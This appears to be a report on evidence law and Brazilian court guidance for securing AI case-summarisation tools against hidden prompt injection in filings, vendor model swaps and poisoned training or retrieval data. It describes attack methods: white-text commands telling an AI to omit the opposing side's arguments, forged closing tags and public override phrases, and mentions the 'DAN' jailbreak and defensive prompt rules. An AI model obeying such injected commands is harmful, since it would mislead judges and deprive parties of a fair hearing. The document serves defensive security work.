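The answer depends on who used the system, as well as on the country.

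| Jurisdiction | When a party offers the output as evidence | When the court itself uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | The party offering it, to a low standard for authenticity and a higher one for expert evidence | No evidence rule requires anyone to show it |
| England and Wales | Nobody, until the opponent produces evidence of a fault; then the party relying on it | No evidence rule requires anyone to show it |
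| European Union | National law decides | The supplier, if a regulator asks, from December 2027 |
| Brazil | The party that produced a document, if the other side disputes its authenticity; the party that calls a document false | The court, through internal records and audits |

In the first column, the English rule is the hardest on a person accused on the basis of computer evidence. A defendant in a US federal court can at least insist that the prosecution produce something, even if a certificate is enough. The practical difference shrinks once the prosecution submits the certificate, because the defendant then needs evidence to challenge it and faces the same lack of access. Kidron's question about access is therefore as important as the formal burden. The March amendment in the Lords would have addressed both, since it also called for court rules giving a reasonable opportunity to challenge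 a system's reliability.

Brazil's code of civil procedure assigns the burden of proof according to how a document is challenged, which could itself cause disputes. Suppose a bank offers an AI-generated analysis of a customer's account. If the customer says that the document isn't the system's real output, the bank must prove that it is. If the customer says that the document is false because the system was rigged, the customer may have to prove it. The judge can shift the burden to the party better placed to produce the evidence, which would probably be the bank if it holds all the logs.

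In the October appeal, the court or its vendor holds the logs, not the opposing bank. Neither the court nor the vendor is a party to the case. A duty to demonstrate compliance to a regulator doesn't help much, because a regulator looks at the system as a whole and may never examine an individual summary. The AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played, but an explanation doesn't supply the logs, and an honest judge who trusted an altered summary would give a mistaken explanation. The appellant would have to persuade the appeal court to order disclosure of another court's technical records, and no rule in any of the four systems specifies what those records must contain.

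## Recommended security practices, followed through one court system

None of these laws specifies the records a losing party would need, but official guidance comes closer. CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026), a technical note on hidden commands, sets out how a Brazilian court should prepare a filing for a model, what to log and how to respond to an attack. It concentrates on attacks through documents, while more general guidance from security agencies and standards bodies covers training data and suppliers in greater depth.

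The council approved the note unanimously. The note advises courts but does not bind them, and the CNJ sent it to them with a circular letter for their "information and possible action". It is the first part of a larger programme, Proseg-IA, which will include a national survey of vulnerabilities, a method for auditing court tools and rules for contracts.

### Extracting text and separating what readers cannot see

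The CNJ recommends that extraction software prevent white text from passing as ordinary text by preserving each passage's font size, colour, contrast with the background, position, layer, opacity and rotation, along with its source document and page.

The software can then separate the text an ordinary reader would see from suspicious text, such as tiny type, hidden layers, unusual metadata and words outside the page. The model works mainly from the visible text. The CNJ sets no thresholds, and choosing them is harder than it sounds. Web designers measure contrast as

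(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05),

where L₁ and L₂ are the brightness of the lighter and darker colours on a scale from 0 to 1. Black on white scores 21 and white on white scores 1. A very pale grey scores about 1.2, and a light grey that an honest law firm might use in a footer scores about 2.3. If a court flagged everything below 1.5, an attacker who knew the threshold could use a slightly darker grey.

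Scanned filings need separate treatment because legitimate scans also contain a hidden layer of text. If comparing that layer with the page image took two seconds a page, checking a month's 10,000 petitions of 20 pages each would take one processor 4.6 days.

The CNJ advises courts not to discard suspicious text silently. The software should keep it out of the model's main input, preserve it, record the page and the reason, and let a person review it. Two state courts had earlier proposed removing such text. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a note by the Minas Gerais courts' intelligence centre, suggests automatic filters that strip out hidden text and metadata. Filtering also protects the model, and the original file normally stays in the case record, but nobody would have a reason to examine that file.

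TJRO's *Segurança de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial no contexto judiciário* (2025), from the state court of Rondônia, requires a process for converting documents to plain text before a model reads them. Conversion removes commands stored in a file's metadata, but it also removes the text's colour and size, so a reader of the converted text can't tell that a lawyer had hidden a passage.

The CNJ prefers to run extraction on a separate system from the model, and suggests that the judiciary's national data store could hold the prepared text. That way, a fault in the summariser could not alter the record of what the petition contained. But the CNJ's *Nota Técnica* (2026), the record of the council's decision, warns that a local weakness can spread through systems that many courts share. A single national extraction program would be easier to inspect than dozens of local ones, but an attacker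 who got past it could use the same method in every court that relied on it.

### Marking case files as untrusted data

Next, the software has to mark which parts of the model's input came from the parties. The CNJ recommends treating filings, attachments, metadata and retrieved documents as untrusted data, and wrapping and labelling them before the model receives them. This helps only to the extent that the model treats the labelled text as untrusted data. Melo & Alcântara's *Prompt Injection em Documentos Judiciais* (2026), a law firm's paper, cites a review of 128 studies in which attacks on unprotected systems reached success rates above 90%. The review found no definitive defence.

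Judges who use a private chatbot have no court software to label the documents. The Federal Regional Court of the Fifth Region, in north-eastern Brazil, wrote a protocol for them to paste in as the first message of a session. The state court of Acre adopted it in July 2026 and reprinted it in CIJAC's *Nota Técnica 24/2026*.

Under its 11 rules, the model should obey only the user's direct messages, treat everything in the case file as material to analyse, and look for warning signs before starting work. These include requests to ignore earlier instructions, claims to speak for the CNJ, invisible characters and doubtful citations. If the model finds a minor sign, it prints a warning and continues. If it finds a serious one, such as an instruction to decide the case in a particular way, it withholds the draft until the user types a set phrase.

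The protocol is free and works with any chatbot. The court acknowledges that the protocol will miss some attacks and raise false alarms, and recommends testing it on the user's own model before routine use. Its success depends on the chatbot's file reader. If the reader returns only words, the model can recognise a hidden passage only by its wording, and might well miss one that reads like ordinary legal argument, as in the Supreme Court appeal.

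Publishing the protocol also helped attackers. It includes the tags that mark where a petition begins and ends, so a litigant can hide a closing tag in the filing and follow it with words that seem to come from the user. The phrases that switch off the protocol or release a withheld draft are public too. The model should ignore these phrases in a document, but it may not reliably distinguish a document from a user's message. Users could reduce this risk by choosing private phrases and adding a random string to the tags.

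The list of warning signs also needs adjusting for Brazilian petitions. One entry is "DAN", the name of a well-known English prompt for bypassing a chatbot's rules. "DANOS MORAIS" (moral damages), a common claim in Brazilian courts, starts with the same letters. The protocol treats isolated strings as minor, so a match would not delay the draft, but clerks who see the same warning every day may stop reading it.

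The Minas Gerais note also includes a shorter defensive prompt, which has a more serious flaw. It tells the model to draft a section fining the party the maximum amount and reporting the lawyer to the bar and prosecutors if it finds a hidden command. Elsewhere, CIJMG advises judges to ask the party about hidden text before imposing that kind of fine, and never to let AI decide the merits of a case. With this prompt, a false alarm could put an already drafted penalty in front of a busy judge. The prompt also asks the model whether it obeyed the hidden command, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

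### Fixed forms and output filters

The CNJ also recommends a fixed answer format for each tool. A summary would contain only the main facts, requests, legal grounds, relevant documents, disputed points and any uncertainties, preferably with a reference to the supporting page or passage. A classification tool would give its proposed category, confidence, reasons and the alternatives.

Page references let a clerk quickly check whether the petition supports a statement in the summary. To help find omissions, software can list the pages that the summary doesn't cite. If the defence of limitation takes up pages 9 to 11 and the summary cites none of them, the clerk will see those pages on the list. A manipulated model could still cite page 9 for a minor point, so the check would not catch every omission.

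Output filters check the finished text against fixed rules outside the model. The CNJ suggests that they look for leaked secrets and, in tools meant only to summarise, for phrases that belong in a ruling, such as "I grant the request". An accurate summary of an appeal may quote the lower court's ruling, so for these phrases an alert would be better than an automatic block.

Since no fixed rule can reliably detect a missing argument, the CNJ wants courts to combine filters with careful extraction, labelled documents, logs and human review.

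### Logs and review by people

Rondônia's court requires its systems to log every interaction, including the date, time, user, prompt and answer. The CNJ's fuller list of what to log also includes links from each answer to the passages the model used, but does not expressly include a hash of the model. A version name is reliable only if the supplier labels its models correctly, so a court should record the hash of the approved manifest alongside the name.

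The CNJ considers human review essential but insufficient. Reviewers need logs, sources and an understanding of how the tool normally behaves. They also need training, because someone who has never seen a manipulated summary may not recognise one. CIJMG is more optimistic, arguing that critical reading and full validation by the judge's staff neutralise any commands that get past the technical filters. That is plausible for a false statement in a draft, but a clerk who reads only the summary can't notice what it leaves out.

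Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino argue in a conference paper in CONPEDI's *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias I* (2026) that if a hidden command works without anyone noticing, its success proves that the court failed to supervise its AI. The argument is strong when a judge signs a draft whose claims have no basis in the file. It is weaker for omissions, because a careful clerk could check every sentence of a summary and still miss a defence that it left out. The fault may then lie with a court that gave the clerk only the summary and a few minutes to check it.

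Official guidance issued in October 2025 for judges in England and Wales also warns them about hidden text and holds them personally responsible for material produced in their name.

### Recording an incident and telling the parties

After a suspected attack, a court needs the inputs, outputs, versions and settings described earlier. The CNJ also wants it to record the alerts, the steps taken to contain the problem and any internal reports. If the attack compromised a system's integrity or security, the judiciary's existing cybersecurity rules apply. These rules provide for local response teams and, where appropriate, a report to a national centre.

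When a system detects a hidden command, the CNJ suggests that the court certify this in the case file, where both parties can see it. The certificate would identify the document, describe the hidden content, state what the system did with it, and give the time and the versions of the model and instructions. The CNJ leaves any punishment to the judge, which matters because a law firm's template can contain old hidden text that the lawyer on the case has never noticed.

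Such a certificate might have settled how the court found the hidden text in the Parauapebas petition. The record of the CNJ's decision cites a news report from the regional labour court, according to which Galileu detected the command, raised an alert and blocked the text. But in the accounts closest to the ruling, a person found it. Both could be true if an alert prompted that person to look.

Certificates could also help measure how common hidden commands are. If an extraction system examines and counts every filing, the court can calculate the share that the system flags, which was not possible with the STJ count that Bonin reported.

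### Three levels of protection

The CNJ warns that introducing every measure at once could strain budgets and lead courts to comply only on paper. It therefore groups the technical measures into three levels of maturity:

- **Initial:** document the tool's purpose and data sources, declare whether it reads outside documents, keep logs, set a policy for confidential data, apply basic output controls and have people supervise it.
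- **Recommended:** extract text safely, separate suspicious content, wrap untrusted data, and use structured answers tied to evidence.
- **Advanced:** have specialists attack the system, adapt the tests to its defences, use software to look for changes in meaning, validate the retrieval base, measure robustness and repeat the audit periodically.

The order leaves a court at the initial level with output filters and human review, which the CNJ considers inadequate on their own, but without the extraction step that would reveal white text. A tool that summarises petitions should not go into use until it has reached the second level. The CNJ partly addresses this weakness by prioritising tools that use generative AI to read outside documents.

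Only the advanced level includes validation of the retrieval base, although one forged notice per question was enough for the attack to succeed in the building regulations experiment. A court could start with a simpler measure and require a second person to approve every document added to the retrieval base.

Testing should start before a tool goes into use. Since November 2025, Rondônia's court has required injection tests as part of approval and random checks of outputs afterwards. The CNJ's proposed audit covers every step from document to answer, with test files containing tiny type, overlapping objects, text outside the page and errors in reading images. The proposal warns that very short tests can create a false sense of security.

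Some of the more complex work may go through a cybersecurity project that the CNJ runs with the United Nations Development Programme, which offers technical and financial support. Courts are also acting on their own. PB Agora's *Prompt Injection* reported that Paraíba's state court introduced new protections for its AI tools on 21 July.

### Training data, access and suppliers

The most detailed general guidance on securing data is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which three US agencies wrote with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommended it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, so courts have to adapt it.

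Its first three practices are to trace where data came from, check its integrity with hashes, and sign the original data and every revision. Whoever makes a change signs it, and a record that accepts only new entries preserves the history. If the summariser's vendor did this with its training petitions, an investigator could find out who replaced a summary and when. If the court did the same with its retrieval base, an insider could not delete a precedent without leaving a trace.

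The NSA recommends signatures that can withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Courts have reason to consider them, because people may need to verify court records decades later. The NSA also recommends strict access controls and protected computing environments. It advises organisations to give a system's output the same security classification as its input, so a summary of a sealed petition should also be sealed.

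Testing has to continue after a tool goes into service. The guidance calls for verifying and validating the model again whenever new data or user feedback is added to it. If the vendor trains the summariser on clerks' corrections, someone who can edit those corrections can influence later versions.

For models from outside suppliers, the NSA recommends asking for assurances about the training data and strongly considering a formal certificate that the system is free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, an honest supplier could sign it for a model with an undiscovered backdoor. A court would learn more if the certificate also listed the data sources and the supplier's checks.

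The CNJ's minimum contract terms cover safe extraction, filters, logs, documentation and an incident plan. They do not expressly require notice of a new model, a signed manifest or a retained copy of the old version. The court should add all three, especially notice that identifies each change, as New Jersey's Supreme Court required for the Alcotest. For existing contracts, the CNJ recommends gradual changes in proportion to the risk, so that essential services do not stop.

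A contract can also refer to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a European standard that ETSI adopted in December 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal, and include securing the supply chain, monitoring behaviour and documenting data, models and prompts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, an earlier specification divided the 13 principles into 72 items an organisation can track. ETSI has also published a guide with examples and a method for assessing compliance, so a court could ask for an assessment instead of a general promise of security.

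Contracts are easier to enforce when both sides use the same names for attacks. In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and their mitigations, which the Fifth Region's protocol lists as a reference. A supplier that agrees to test for "indirect prompt injection" will find it harder to argue later that the contract didn't cover hidden text in a petition.

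### The evidence for each practice and its cost

The official documents rarely give prices or measure how much a practice reduces risk. The table combines their recommendations with the evidence from earlier sections. The figures for staff time and storage are illustrative and are based on an assumed 10,000 petitions a month.

| Practice | Main evidence | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures for models and data | Proof, under standard cryptographic assumptions | Minutes of computing per full check; staff to manage approved keys |
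| Extraction that preserves appearance | Incidents involving white text; expert judgement on the design | New software and a few processor-days a month; false alarms |
| Labelling filings as untrusted | Experiments with mixed results | Little computing; new tests whenever the instructions change |
| Fixed forms with page references | Expert judgement | Development work; awkward results for unusual petitions |
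| Output filters | Reliable by design for exact strings; expert judgement for the rest | Little computing; time spent on false alarms |
| Detailed logs | Incidents, including Horizon and the change to Grok | About 50 GB a month at 5 MB per petition; protection for private data |
| Human review | Incidents in which people found hidden text; expert judgement | 833 hours a month at five minutes per summary |
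| Injection tests before approval | Experiments | Specialist staff and repeated tests |
| Notice of supplier changes | Incidents, including FST and the Alcotest | Negotiation, and possibly a higher price |
| A retained copy of the approved version | Expert judgement | About 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters; licence terms |

Human review is by far the largest expense, at roughly five full-time jobs. Better extraction and page references could pay for themselves if they let clerks spend most of that time on doubtful summaries. No study described here has measured whether this happens in a court.

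### A petition with hidden text

Suppose a claimant sues a bank, the bank pleads limitation, and the claimant's lawyer files a 12-page reply. Page 9 contains a command, in white 3-point type, that orders any AI summarising the case to leave out the other side's arguments and mark the case as extremely urgent. CIJMG gives this command as an example. The table follows the reply through a version of the court's tool with all the controls described above.

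| Step | Control | Record | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply arrives | The court stores the original PDF and its hash | Hash, time and the account that filed it | The hash identifies the file but doesn't show that it is harmless |
| Extraction | Separate software reads the words and their appearance | White 3-point text on page 9 | Altered fonts or a software bug may hide the difference |
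| Separation | The software keeps the suspicious text from the model | The passage, its location and the reason | A command in ordinary black type goes through |
| Input to the model | The software labels the visible text as an untrusted filing | The exact input, versions and settings | The model may obey a visible command anyway |
| Summary | The model fills in fixed fields with page references | The summary and a list of pages it does not cite | A cited page may still contain an omitted argument |
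| Output check | Filters look for secrets, missing fields and phrases from rulings | The filters that ran and any alerts | A fluent, incomplete summary passes |
| Review | A clerk reads page 9 and any uncited pages | The clerk's name, the time and any corrections | A hurried clerk may approve the summary unread |
| Case file | The court certifies the detection | The document, content, action taken, time and versions | Readers may assume that the lawyer acted deliberately |

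The model never receives the command, so the summary should include the bank's limitation defence. The certificate lets the bank respond, and the judge can ask the claimant's lawyer for an explanation before considering a penalty. The clerk removes any urgent label that the evidence doesn't support.

If an older version of the tool had already summarised the reply, the court would need to rerun that version with and without the hidden text to find out whether the command had worked. The CNJ lists such controlled reprocessing as one reason to preserve the versions and settings.

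Visible commands are a greater danger to this system than hidden ones. Suppose extraction misses 10% of hidden commands, the model follows 20% of those it receives, and the clerk misses 70% of the resulting omissions. A hidden command then succeeds in 1.4% of attempts (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7). If the attacker writes the command in black type and words it like ordinary legal text, extraction offers no protection and the success rate rises to 14%. These rates are invented, and real failures may not be independent, but the example shows why a court needs safeguards beyond detecting white text.

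### A model replaced by its supplier

In a second case, the vendor changes the model and nobody tampers with a filing. The vendor runs the summariser on its own servers, and on 1 March it replaces version 3 with a cheaper model under the same product name. The contract requires notice, but the vendor's staff treat the change as routine maintenance and don't report it.

The vendor hosts the model and offers no attestation, so the court relies on test petitions. During April, it sends 299 of them through ordinary accounts. In 24 cases, the new summary omits an argument that version 3 had included. When the court tested version 3 against itself before approving it, about 1% of summaries differed in this way, which would be about three in 299. The result is strong evidence of a change, but it doesn't show what the vendor changed or why.

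On 30 April the court suspends the tool, and clerks start summarising petitions by hand. The court tells the vendor to preserve both models, its deployment records and its logs before it asks for any fix. Otherwise an engineer hurrying to restore version 3 might delete the replacement and the best evidence of what happened. The CNJ's list of incidents for the response plan does not specifically mention an unannounced change of model, but the judiciary's cybersecurity rules cover events that compromise a system's integrity.

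The court must then establish when the change occurred. The vendor's records give 1 March, but the vendor benefits if the affected period appears short. If the court's logs contain only the product name, an independent expert with access to version 3 can measure how likely that model was to have written the stored summaries from February and March. A clear shift in that likelihood at the beginning of March would support the vendor's date.

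When the court restores version 3, it should restore everything it approved with that version, including the templates, settings, standing instructions and extraction program, because nobody has tested the old weights with new templates. The court should keep the current retrieval base, after checking the changes made to it, because rolling it back to February would remove any laws and precedents added since then.

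Before restarting the tool, technicians confirm that the files match the approved manifest and that the fixed tests give the expected results. They also check whether anyone has discovered a security flaw in version 3 since its approval. If the vendor has deleted version 3, clerks must continue by hand until the court validates a replacement. To prevent this, the contract could require an independent company to hold a copy, which the court could use if the vendor failed to provide one.

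The review of past cases takes longer. The unapproved model wrote about 20,000 summaries in March and April. The court runs version 3 on the stored petitions, and software compares the arguments listed in the old and new summaries. If 8% differ, clerks have 1,600 cases to check, which takes about 267 hours at ten minutes each. Some differences will be ordinary variation between runs, and version 3 may be wrong, so the clerks compare both summaries with the petition. They also check a random sample of the matching pairs for arguments that both versions missed.

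Clerks should begin with cases awaiting a ruling, where a corrected summary can still reach the judge in time, and with recent rulings where the deadline for an appeal is approaching. If a ruling is already final, the parties still need to know about the faulty summary, because they may be able to reopen the case through an exceptional procedure.

The court has to contact the parties itself. *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) describes a manual from Rio de Janeiro's school for judges that says AI can assist with nearly every stage of preparing a decision. Judges rarely disclose this use, so few litigants would know that the incident might concern them. The court could extend the CNJ's certificate idea to these cases, stating which model wrote the summary and attaching the correction.

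A judge who read the petition itself may have considered the missing argument anyway. The judge can say so, but the parties should be able to respond, since the judge may not remember one petition among hundreds.

The 1,600 petitions include the one from the running example, whose main defence the tool left out of its summary in March. A clerk can add the defence to the summary in May, before the judge rules in June. Without the test petitions, the losing side would first have raised the omission on appeal in October, when the court might no longer have had version 3 for comparison.
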